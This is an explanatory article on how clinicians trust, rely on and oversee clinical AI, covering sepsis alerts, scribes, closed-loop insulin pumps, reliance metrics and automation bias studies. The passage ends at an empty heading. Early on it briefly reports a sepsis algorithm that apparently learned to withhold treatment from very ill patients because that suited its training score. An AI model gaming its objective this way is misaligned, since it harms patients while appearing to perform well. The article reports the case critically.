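# Clinician trust in AI, professional autonomy, and alerts and feedback that keep staff aware of what an AI is doing

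## AI in clinical work, and three things staff ask of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare is software that does part of the work of diagnosing, documenting or treating patients, usually by applying patterns found in large amounts of past data. Hospitals use it to read scans, watch for early signs of infection, write up consultations and, in a few devices, adjust drug doses automatically. The clinicians who work alongside it (doctors, nurses, clinical officers, pharmacists) are still responsible for the patient. Whether the software makes care safer therefore depends partly on its accuracy and partly on how far clinicians trust it, whether they can overrule it, and whether they know what it has just done.

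Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) argued in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that researchers mostly test an algorithm alone, on a narrow task, while the problems involving people tend to start once a hospital puts it into a working team. One of their examples concerns sepsis, the body's runaway and often fatal response to an infection. Developers trained an algorithm to recommend treatment for sepsis and found that, on average, fewer patients died when the doctors' decisions matched the algorithm's. Critics then pointed out that it had apparently learned not to treat very ill patients, which suited the scoring rule used in training but would be no use on a ward. A doctor at the bedside might well catch an error like that, but only if they were still checking the algorithm's recommendations.

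### Software that advises, drafts or acts

Decision support advises a clinician, who then decides. A current example is the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, which a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University developed and the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in May 2026. It continuously reads hospital patients' electronic records and flags those who may be developing sepsis before anyone suspects it. According to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026), the tool has helped doctors detect cases two to 48 hours earlier and has reduced deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. The mortality figure comes from Johns Hopkins, and the head of the laboratory also founded and runs the company behind the product, so independent confirmation would be useful.

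After a flag, the nurse or doctor still has to look at the patient, order tests, perhaps start antibiotics, or conclude that the flag is wrong. For that they need some idea of how often the flags are right. The company Bayesian Health (2026) says that 2 to 4% of acute-care patients have sepsis. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 patients in 1,000 have it, and that a tool catches 25 of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Staff would then see nearly 50 false flags alongside the 25 true ones. Bayesian Health says that clinicians tune out older sepsis monitors for roughly this reason. The tool would also miss five patients with sepsis, so staff can't assume that a patient without a flag doesn't have it.

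Drafting software produces text that a clinician will sign. Ambient scribes such as Microsoft's Dragon Copilot record a consultation and turn it into a draft note, and similar tools draft replies to patients' messages. These drafts affect care indirectly, because the next doctor will read the note as a colleague's account of what happened and the patient will read the reply as advice from their own clinic. The clinician therefore has to remember what the patient said and what the examination found, check the draft against that, and correct it before signing. Some of the most important errors are hard to spot, because nothing on the page shows that an allergy was left out or a finding was invented.

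Automated action is a step in care that the system takes itself, and insulin pumps are the clearest current example. Insulin lowers blood sugar. Too little raises a surgical patient's risk of infection and other complications, and too much causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. Krutkyte, Goerg and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative Fully Closed-loop Versus Usual Care Glucose Management in Adults*, tested an automatic system on patients having major abdominal surgery at two Swiss hospitals. A sensor under the skin measured glucose every five minutes, and a phone app recalculated the infusion rate every 8 to 12 minutes and sent it to the pump. The 18 patients on the system spent 80% of the time in the target range of 5.6 to 10.0 mmol/L (millimoles per litre), compared with 54% for the 19 patients under usual care. Neither group had much hypoglycaemia, even though the pump gave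 a median of 34 units of insulin a day and usual care gave 3.5.

Such systems are now entering ordinary hospital practice. In September 2026 a panel of 26 specialists, Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues (2026), in *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring*, recommended that patients who come into hospital with an automated insulin system keep it running if they can manage it safely. (The statement covers adults who are not critically ill, and the panel graded the evidence for this recommendation as fairly weak.)

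No clinician approves each dose from a pump like this. Someone starts the system and sets its target, and after that a clinician can only interrupt it. Staff therefore need to know whether the pump is in automatic mode, whether the sensor reading is believable, and whether the insulin is actually getting into the patient. In the Swiss trial, a pump that dropped out of automatic mode fell back to a flat rate worth 20% of the patient's estimated daily insulin. A nurse who missed the change would think the patient was still getting continuously adjusted treatment. Olsen and colleagues want staff to record which mode the pump is in, to check the sensor against bedside blood tests for the first 24 hours, and to act on the lower reading when the two disagree. During surgery the anaesthetist must be able to suspend or disconnect the pump. Sujan and colleagues (2020) call clinicians both users and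 supervisors of the system, because they have to know how to load the syringe and also how to recognise when the machine is in conditions its designers didn't plan for.

### An imagined pump in an English intensive care unit

The stakes are higher in intensive care because patients are sicker and their need for insulin changes quickly. Staff there mostly manage it by hand. *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units* (2026) describes a continuous insulin drip as the standard treatment, and as labour-intensive because it requires frequent glucose tests and dose changes, mostly by nurses. Some automation already exists. In *Artificial pancreas*, Kitagawa, Munekage and colleagues (2025) review a Japanese bedside machine, the STG-55, that continuously draws a little blood (under 2 mL an hour), measures its sugar and infuses insulin or glucose to hold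 a target. Its main weakness is that treatment stops when the blood sampling fails, and restarting it means more work for busy nurses.

A more ambitious pump, which exists only as a scenario, is a good test case for most of the questions about trust and control. Human-factors specialists, NHS Digital and clinicians at the Royal Derby Hospital developed the scenario for a project on the safety of autonomous infusion pumps. They borrowed the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). The imagined pump is at level 5, while current "smart" pumps, which can check the identity of the drug and the patient, are at level 2.

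The patient in the scenario is 68, has type 2 diabetes, and has developed sepsis from pneumonia. In the manual version, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information, programs the insulin pump, starts it, and then keeps reviewing blood sugar results and adjusting the rate according to a protocol. In the autonomous version, the checks run by barcode, and the pump selects the treatment protocol that best fits the patient's records, programs itself, and starts without final human confirmation. It measures blood sugar continuously through a line in a central vein and adjusts the insulin rate accordingly, sometimes in anticipation of a change. Within set limits, it gradually develops a protocol for this patient.

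Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, interviewed 26 people about the scenario between May and November 2019. Four were former intensive-care patients, 13 were hospital staff, five developed medical devices or AI, and four worked in regulation or standards. The interviews lasted 20 to 45 minutes, and the team coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes. The interviews yielded three requirements for how people and the pump should work together.

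One is that clinicians keep their autonomy, meaning their recognised authority to decide on a patient's care and answer for it. Intensive-care nurses often spend a whole shift with a single patient, feel responsible for that patient and want control of the treatment. Participants suggested that a manual override, a way to stop or reverse what the pump is doing, would help them feel in control. (Feeling in control and being in control can come apart, and an interview about an imaginary device only reaches the first.)

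Staff also asked for feedback and alerts that show what the AI is doing. An alert draws attention at a particular moment, whereas feedback here means a view that is always available. Participants wanted to know what the pump was doing, and wanted it to check the same things they would check themselves. A member of the hospital's education staff saw that alerts would be hard to design. Suppose the plan was one or two millilitres of insulin an hour, under a regime that goes up to four. The pump has reached four, and after 15 minutes the patient's blood sugar is still 25, far above any normal target. Somebody has to decide whether the pump should go to six, eight or twelve, and when it should signal that something is wrong. No general principle settles where to set that threshold, and a low one will interrupt nurses for patients who would have improved without their help.

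The last requirement is that clinicians can build trust in the AI, where trust is roughly the attitude that a system will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Sujan and colleagues reason that without this trust, clinicians might not use the pump or might work against it. Some of the developers feared that people would distrust AI because it was unfamiliar. The educator who asked about the insulin rate feared instead that colleagues would grow complacent and "trust it too much". A designer who heard only the developers would try to increase everyone's trust, which could make the ward less safe if the educator is right.

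The interview guide covered patient experience, working practices, safety assurance, regulation and incident investigation, with no heading for trust, autonomy or alerts. These three topics therefore probably came up when people talked about their work, though a follow-up question may have prompted them. This is some evidence that staff really have these concerns, but the study can't show how common they are. Of the 13 hospital staff, four were nurses, three worked in education, two were pharmacists and three managed business, IT or equipment. The only person the paper lists as a doctor was an anaesthetic trainee. All the staff and patients came from one hospital, and the clinician leading the study there approached them, which may have favoured people interested in the subject.

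The main limitation is that nobody had used the pump, and a larger sample would not fix that. People are not very good at predicting how they will behave around a machine that works nearly all the time. The 2020 paper by Sujan and colleagues cites an experiment with self-driving cars in which drivers were trained and specifically warned about the car's limits. Within a week they were spending most of the journey on their phones or reading. Before the experiment, those drivers might well have asked for a good display of what the car was doing. Nurses differ from these drivers in having a patient in front of them, but the experiment is still a reason to treat the interviews as evidence of what staff want, and to look elsewhere for evidence of whether those features work.

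### From feedback to safer care

The three requirements depend on one another. Feedback and alerts give clinicians situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. This awareness lets them take control when they should and trust the system when it deserves it. Control and well-placed trust then make care safer. One of the project's recommendations to industry, listed in the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, is that developers should design for situation awareness.

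Suppose the display for the 68-year-old with sepsis shows that the pump has raised the insulin rate three times in an hour, but the patient's blood sugar has not changed. The nurse sees this, suspects that the infusion line has come loose, and expects the blood sugar to stay high until someone fixes it. The nurse stops the pump and checks the line. The next night the blood sugar rises again, but the display shows it responding to the insulin, so the nurse leaves the pump alone.

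Every step in that story can fail. The nurse may not look at the display, or may have silenced a dozen other alarms that hour. A nurse who sees the problem may still be unable to deal with it. Several participants in the Derby interviews had watched colleagues' skills fade after earlier systems arrived, and a nurse who hasn't set an insulin rate by hand for a year may be slow to do it under pressure. Feedback also doesn't automatically produce the right kind of trust. A polished display might raise trust in a good pump and a bad one equally, so studies should measure whether trust falls when the pump is wrong.

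An override helps only when the clinician's judgement in that case is better than the machine's, so control does not guarantee safety, though people probably take that step for granted more readily than any other. Krutkyte and colleagues got much better blood sugar levels from a system that set the doses by itself, and if a pump usually outperforms the staff, encouraging them to intervene more often could make care worse. The case for feedback and overrides therefore rests mostly on the occasions when the pump fails, and small trials provide little evidence about those. No patient in the Swiss trial had a serious adverse event that the researchers attributed to the study, but with 18 people on the pump, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no such events even if the true rate were about 15%.

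Blood sugar levels are easy to measure but can mislead as a sign of safety. Kitagawa and colleagues recount the NICE-SUGAR trial, in which intensive-care staff kept one group of patients within a tight target of 81 to 108 mg/dL (4.5 to 6.0 mmol/L) and the other below 180 mg/dL (10 mmol/L). After 90 days, 27.5% of the tightly controlled group had died, against 24.9% of the other group, and severe hypoglycaemia was far more common (6.8% against 0.5%). A later trial with 9,230 patients, which used an algorithm to guide the insulin, found no difference in 90-day deaths between tight and loose control. A display that helped nurses keep patients within NICE-SUGAR's tight target would have appeared successful on the glucose charts, even though more patients might have died.

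## Trust, reliance and what it means for trust to be calibrated

Trust ratings measure what staff think of a tool, so they can mislead a hospital about how staff use it. For example, a survey can find that staff trust a sepsis tool without showing whether they open it, or whether they act mainly on the flags that are correct.

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, which people often confuse in ordinary speech. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review covering settings from cockpits to paper mills, treats trust as an attitude held by someone who has something to lose if the system fails. Reliance is behaviour, such as giving the dose that a system recommends. Intentions and circumstances affect whether trust leads to reliance. For example, a doctor may trust a tool and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on.

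A system's trustworthiness is how good it actually is at its job. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, distinguish this from how trustworthy the system seems to its users. They add that computer scientists mostly study actual trustworthiness while human-factors researchers mostly study perceived trustworthiness, so the two are rarely reported together for the same task. Acceptance is a willingness to have the tool as part of one's work at all, though some authors use the word to mean following the tool's advice regardless of its quality.

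Trust in an AI tool and reliance on it can differ widely, as two invented examples show. A nurse thinks that most sepsis flags are wrong but orders a blood test and calls the doctor after every one because ward policy requires it, so the nurse relies on the tool fully despite trusting it little. A doctor on the same ward gives the tool the highest rating in the staff survey but never opens it, because that takes four extra clicks in the middle of a ward round. Training that raised the nurse's trust would not change patients' care, but removing the doctor's extra clicks might change it considerably. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

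Some researchers include more in their definition of trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of healthcare studies, treats trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Lee and See object that such definitions mix trust up with everything else that affects whether people use a machine, such as workload and self-confidence. Under a willingness definition, a nurse who sets insulin by hand because they are confident they can do it well might count as distrusting the pump. The attitude definition leaves open whether the nurse trusts the pump, which seems right.

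### What trust rests on, and how finely it should vary

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including its past record. For an insulin pump, that might be how often it has kept patients' blood glucose in range. Process is how the system works, and whether its method suits the present situation. Purpose is why the developers built it, and whether staff are using it for that. A pump designed for stable surgical patients could have an excellent record and a sensible algorithm and still be a poor choice for someone with sepsis.

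People also infer one kind of information from another, for example a sound method from a good record. Trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile. A nurse who knows only the pump's record may give up on it after one bad night. A nurse who understands how the pump uses its sensor can see that a loose sensor explains the bad night, and can go on trusting the dose calculation.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

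Trust that matches a system's capability overall also needs resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust varies with the system's capability. Suppose a dosing tool chooses a good insulin rate for 95% of ordinary patients but only 60% of patients on steroids. If a nurse trusts it almost equally for both groups, that trust has poor resolution, even if it is about right on average. Functional specificity means trusting the parts of a system separately, for instance the glucose sensor but not the dose calculation. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, so that it falls while the sensor is faulty and recovers after someone replaces it. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* needed to know how reliable their navigation system was that day, though they may have had a fair idea of its reliability over a year.

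Diagrams of calibration tend to hide the difficulty of putting trust and trustworthiness on a common scale. Wong and colleagues plot both from 0 to 1 and call the diagonal calibrated, but a score of 4 out of 5 on a questionnaire has no natural equivalent in correct doses per hundred. It is fairly easy to tell whether trust moves in the right direction when a system gets worse, but much harder to tell whether someone's trust is at the right level. This is one reason to look at behaviour instead.

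People also differ in how much they trust a system before they have seen it do anything. A later review by Hoff and Bashir (2015), also called *Trust in automation*, examined 127 experiments from 101 papers and found three layers of variation in trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the setting and the task, so the same nurse may trust the same pump less when the patient is sicker. Learned trust comes from experience with this system or earlier ones. Alerts and displays probably affect mostly learned trust, since designers can't do much to change a nurse's general tendency to trust automation.

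People with a trusting disposition may be better at noticing when automation fails. Lee and See cite an experiment in which participants who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 19% for low scorers. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. One surprising experiment is thin support for that explanation, but it is a good reason not to select staff for scepticism.

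### Counting good and bad reliance

To measure calibration in behaviour, researchers need to know what the person would have done without the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. They set aside the cases where the two initially agree, because nobody can tell whether a person who sticks with an agreed answer is relying on the AI or on themselves. From the rest they calculate two fractions:

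- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1. A low RAIR means under-reliance, and a low RSR means over-reliance.

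Here is a constructed example with 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has sepsis. The clinician's first answer and the AI's answer are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the AI is right in 20, and only the clinician is right in 10. Alone, the clinician would get 70 right and the AI 80. If agreed answers stand, the result after advice is:

Final accuracy (%) = 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR

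A clinician who accepts all of the AI's advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, which gives 60 + 20 + 0 = 80. A more cautious clinician who keeps every right answer and accepts half of the AI's corrections has a RAIR of 0.5 and an RSR of 1, which also gives 60 + 10 + 10 = 80.

The accepting clinician gave up the right answer for ten people. The cautious clinician gave up no right answers, but kept ten wrong ones that the AI could have corrected. Their average accuracy is the same, so it can't show whether reliance is appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference matters ethically, because wrong advice produced the accepting clinician's errors, while the cautious clinician would have made the same errors without the AI. The difference can also matter clinically. If the accepting clinician's ten errors were missed cases of sepsis, and the cautious clinician's were unnecessary blood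 tests, the cautious clinician is much safer.

Oddly, Schemmer and colleagues still judge success by average accuracy. They call reliance appropriate when the person with the AI does better than either would alone, so both clinicians fail because they only equalled the AI. To pass in this example, a clinician's RSR must be greater than 2 × (1 − RAIR). Someone who accepts 80% of the AI's corrections would have to keep more than 40% of their own right answers when the AI is wrong. But someone with a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0.3 would also pass, with 83 correct answers, despite abandoning seven out of ten of those right answers. RAIR and RSR therefore seem more informative than whether someone passes.

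In this example, a clinician who can't tell good advice from bad would do best to accept the AI's answer every time. Suppose the clinician switches to it in a fixed share *p* of disagreements. On average, RAIR is then *p* and RSR is 1 − *p*, so final accuracy is 70 + 10*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for errors that are random and leave no pattern to detect. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use a similar idea in their measure, which compares people's results with the best anyone could achieve by combining the information in the human's and the AI's answers. If those two answers are the only information available, the best possible score is 80, because the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements.

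Getting from 80 towards the maximum of 90 requires further information, such as a loose infusion line or something the patient said that is not in the record. Clinicians can calibrate their trust case by case only when errors leave a trace they can notice. Much of the argument for feedback displays depends on whether they make such traces visible.

### What the usual measures miss

The two clinicians in the example look quite different on some common measures and identical on others.

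| Measure | Accepts everything | Keeps right answers, takes half the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy where first answers differed | 67% | 67% |
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 80% |
| Switches, as a share of disagreements | 100% | 33% |
| Overrides, as a share of all advice | 0% | 20% |
| RAIR | 1 | 0.5 |
| RSR | 0 | 1 |

A clinician's rate of agreement with an AI can match the AI's accuracy even when the clinician's trust is poorly calibrated. The cautious clinician agrees with the AI 80% of the time, and the AI is right 80% of the time, yet half of that clinician's overrides reject correct advice. Schoeffer and colleagues give a starker example, in which an AI is right in seven decisions out of ten and a person follows it in seven. Depending on which seven the person follows, the final accuracy is 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%.

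Switching rates have the same weakness. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. The cautious clinician's 33% would also describe someone who switched only in the ten cases where their own answer was right, and who would finish with 60 correct answers. For a quantity such as an insulin rate, researchers can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift towards the AI's answer. A nurse who would have chosen 4 units an hour but settles on 6 after seeing a recommendation of 8 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5 whether the right rate was 4, 6 or 8.

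Override rates are the easiest behavioural measure for a hospital to collect, because the software can log them and staff don't have to record an initial answer before seeing the AI's advice. But a high rate could mean that staff ignore good advice or that they sensibly reject bad advice, and a low rate could mean that the advice is excellent or that nobody checks it. To tell which, someone has to review a sample of both overridden and accepted cases. Even then, a click on "accept" for a drug recommendation doesn't prove that anyone gave the drug.

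Healthcare studies usually measure trust in AI with questionnaires. Strong and colleagues found that 57 of 140 studies of clinicians or patients working with AI measured trust, and 41 of those 57 used self-report. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Self-reported reliance was therefore related to behaviour, but too weakly to be a good basis for judging whether a ward is safe.

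Trust ratings can also stay the same while behaviour changes. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. When the advice came with highlighted words as an explanation, people who had first answered wrongly switched to the AI's correct answer 39% of the time (the RAIR), against 30% without the explanation, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Average trust was almost the same, at 4.40 out of 7 with the explanation and 4.45 without it. Researchers who measured only trust would have concluded that the explanations had no effect. Questionnaires are better for finding out why people behave as they do. For example, they can identify a nurse who follows every flag under protest, which a log of clicks can't.

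RAIR and RSR are the best of these measures for judging calibration, if researchers report both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for instance, example-based explanations raised RAIR but lowered RSR. Both measures require an independent first answer, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that much real work doesn't include one because the advice arrives with the case. Asking for a first answer may also change behaviour, since people tend to anchor on what they have already said.

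RSR can also rest on very few cases. In the constructed example there are ten, and a clinician who kept eight of the ten right answers could have a true rate from about 44% to 97%. Such cases become rarer as the AI gets more accurate. Experimenters often compensate by showing participants a larger share of errors. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was right 86% of the time, but they chose the reviews so that participants saw it right only half the time. People may well treat an AI that is wrong half the time differently from one that is rarely wrong.

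Most of this evidence also doesn't come from clinicians. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether reliance was appropriate, and 20 of them used laypeople or crowd workers. The reviewers also note that the measures assume a fixed right answer, which generated text often lacks. It isn't obvious how to calculate RSR for a draft consultation note with one invented finding and nine good sentences. A pump that acts by itself poses a different problem, because the nurse never gives a first answer. Researchers could ask nurses, before they look at the pump, to write down the rate they would have chosen, but this would add a lot of work on a busy ward.

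### What acute-care clinicians reported

The best recent evidence on clinicians' attitudes to AI in high-stakes care comes from Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. They surveyed 57 intensive-care and emergency staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta between February and April 2025, and interviewed 11 people. Of the 57, 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases trust, and 79% thought that over-reliance could harm patients.

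Darla and colleagues read the 32-point gap between the 79% and the 47% as a sign that trust depends on transparency. The gap is weak evidence for this, because one question was about what would raise trust and the other was about how good AI is now, so the answers aren't on the same scale. A clinician could consistently agree that understanding raises trust whether they think the tools are unreliable or superb. The respondents also endorsed only *more* trust. Nobody asked them whether understanding would help them trust the right outputs, and it would take experiments to find out whether explanations do that.

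Trust also varied with how ill the patient was. Among respondents, 75% said they would trust AI for a stable ward patient, 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill one. Darla and colleagues call this situational trust, using Hoff and Bashir's term. The survey can't show whether this trust is calibrated, because it didn't measure how reliable AI is for each kind of patient. Respondents may believe that AI does worse with sicker patients, or they may think it does equally well but require more reliability when a mistake could kill. The second view would be reasonable even if AI were no worse in intensive care.

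In the interviews, five doctors and advanced practitioners worked through a case of septic shock. They were sceptical of AI for routine steps, such as the initial fluids, and more open to it for harder choices, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. That is roughly the reverse of what the survey would suggest, though five people are too few to settle it. One nurse said, "I only trust AI 50%", and described reasoning through each case independently. The nurse presumably meant something like "I always check", which is a statement about reliance, because a tool that was literally right half the time on a yes-or-no question would be no better than a coin toss.

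Darla and colleagues also showed interviewees mock alerts based on a tool that recommends which fluid to give to infected patients. Ten of the 11 preferred an alert that let them accept or reject a recommended change over one that made the change unless they cancelled it. The researchers warn that the designs clinicians prefer may not work best, because busy staff can easily miss an optional recommendation. Eight of the 11 preferred an alert that didn't mention AI. Removing the label might get more clinicians to follow the advice, but it would also take away a fact they need to judge it.

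The study collected opinions at one academic centre and didn't observe anyone using AI with a patient. Participation was voluntary, 35 of the 57 respondents had never used AI in clinical practice, and several of the researchers also work on the trial of the fluid tool.

### Whether to aim for higher trust

Higher trust has practical value beyond getting staff to use a tool. Lee and See point out that trust takes the place of supervision when people can't watch everything. However good an automatic insulin pump is, it saves little work for a nurse who rechecks every rate by hand, and RAIR and RSR don't measure that extra work. When a system is reliable but staff neglect it, it makes sense to try to raise their trust.

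Even there, trust is a means to more accurate decisions. Suppose the hospital in the constructed example runs a campaign to persuade the cautious clinician that the AI is excellent. If the clinician then accepts all of the AI's corrections and still keeps every right answer, accuracy rises from 80 to 90. If the campaign instead makes the clinician always defer to the AI, RAIR rises to 1 and RSR falls to 0. Trust as measured by the survey goes up, but accuracy stays at 80 because ten patients gain and ten others lose.

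Higher trust is not a proper design goal in itself. Developers can make a system more reliable or its failures easier to notice, and both are worth doing even if trust ratings never change. Making failures more visible may lower the ratings for a while, which would be an improvement if staff had been trusting a pump more than they should.

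## How clinicians come to accept wrong advice and reject right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking for oneself, which leads clinicians to repeat the system's errors. Clinicians also make the opposite mistake and reject or ignore correct advice. Trying to correct either mistake can easily make the other worse.

### How automation bias develops

Suppose a breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung, and the software suggests pneumonia. The doctor might have listed four possible causes and asked about recent flights and swollen legs, but asks fewer questions because an answer is already on the screen. Pneumonia also becomes an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. When the chest X-ray comes back clear, the doctor puts it down to early pneumonia instead of reconsidering the diagnosis. These steps reinforce one another,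 because a doctor who never asked about the legs has less contrary evidence to explain away.

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* provides fairly direct evidence for anchoring. It found that clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when they first read an explanation from a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT).

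*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information against it, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews two mammography experiments, one on following an AI's wrong suggestions and one on missing cancers that the AI also missed. In the first, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when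 it was wrong. In the second experiment, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, they typically caught 71% of cancers on their own and 39% with the AI. That study is small, but errors of omission are probably harder to guard against in general, because there is no suggestion for the reader to check.

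Following wrong advice is automation bias only when the clinician had, or could easily have got, information that should have changed the answer. Deferring to a more accurate AI can be the best available policy even though it leads to some errors, as in the earlier example of 100 decisions. The doctor who accepted the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia had a clear X-ray and could have asked about the patient's legs in a few seconds, so that was automation bias. If every sign had pointed to pneumonia and the AI were right in 95% of such cases, following it would have been sensible even though it turned out to be wrong.

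*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as checking gets harder, and the same distinction applies to this finding. Some of that deference is reasonable, because a 20-minute check takes time from other patients. The problem is also not specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

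### Planted errors and trained doctors

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured automation bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

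The results appeared first as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and later in the journal NEJM AI. Physicians in the group with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read the errors was probably even larger, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

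Automation bias explains only part of that gap. The trial had no group working without AI, so the physicians who got bad advice on three cases were compared with physicians who got good advice on them. Even a doctor who spotted every error would have had less help than a doctor in the other group. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that AI advice raised American doctors' scores by 7 to 10 points. If it helped about as much in Pakistan, losing it on half of the cases would explain three to five of the 14 points, and the errors would still account for most of the difference.

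The trial casts doubt on using a training course as a hospital's main safeguard. These doctors had studied how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. But Sánchez points out that everyone in the trial had taken the course, so nobody knows whether untrained doctors would have lost 14 points or 30. Training may well help but not be enough. The same group has since tested an added behavioural nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

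### Learning from patients' outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians lose misplaced trust in an AI when they see how their patients do, under conditions that made learning much easier than it is in a hospital. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of these patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

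In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others, so the second group had about five fewer recoveries per 30 patients. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 (70 minus 20), but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

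In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2, which differed by only two to four points from those in the first experiment, where the drug was very useful.

Vinas and colleagues suggest that people mostly use a treatment where they expect it to work, and then see many recoveries. In the second experiment, the average physician treated 23 or 24 of the "highly sensitive" patients and would have seen about 16 recover. Those recoveries were weak evidence that the drug worked, because most of the few untreated patients recovered too. The average rating of 67.6 is close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients, so many physicians may have ignored the untreated ones. They had a much better comparison for the "less sensitive" patients, with about 11 treated and 19 untreated, but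 they still rated a useless drug at 47.

Physicians in the first experiment also reported how reliable they thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer reliably predicted how far they followed the labels, so sceptical doctors may still follow them carelessly.

These experiments are quite artificial. The physicians came from an online survey platform, the disease was invented, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. The experiments also lacked a comparison with labels from a human expert. An earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern without presenting the labels as an AI's work, so the problem may lie with labels in general. In practice, doctors also have patient histories and medical knowledge to draw on. But outcomes on a ward arrive later, are often incomplete, and depend on several treatments at once, so I don't expect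 learning to be easier there.

Experience with real software gives some support for this. Sánchez recounts how hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it caught only a third of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw those alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily estimate the error rate unless someone collected and compared the outcomes.

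### Whether the doctor or the AI should answer first

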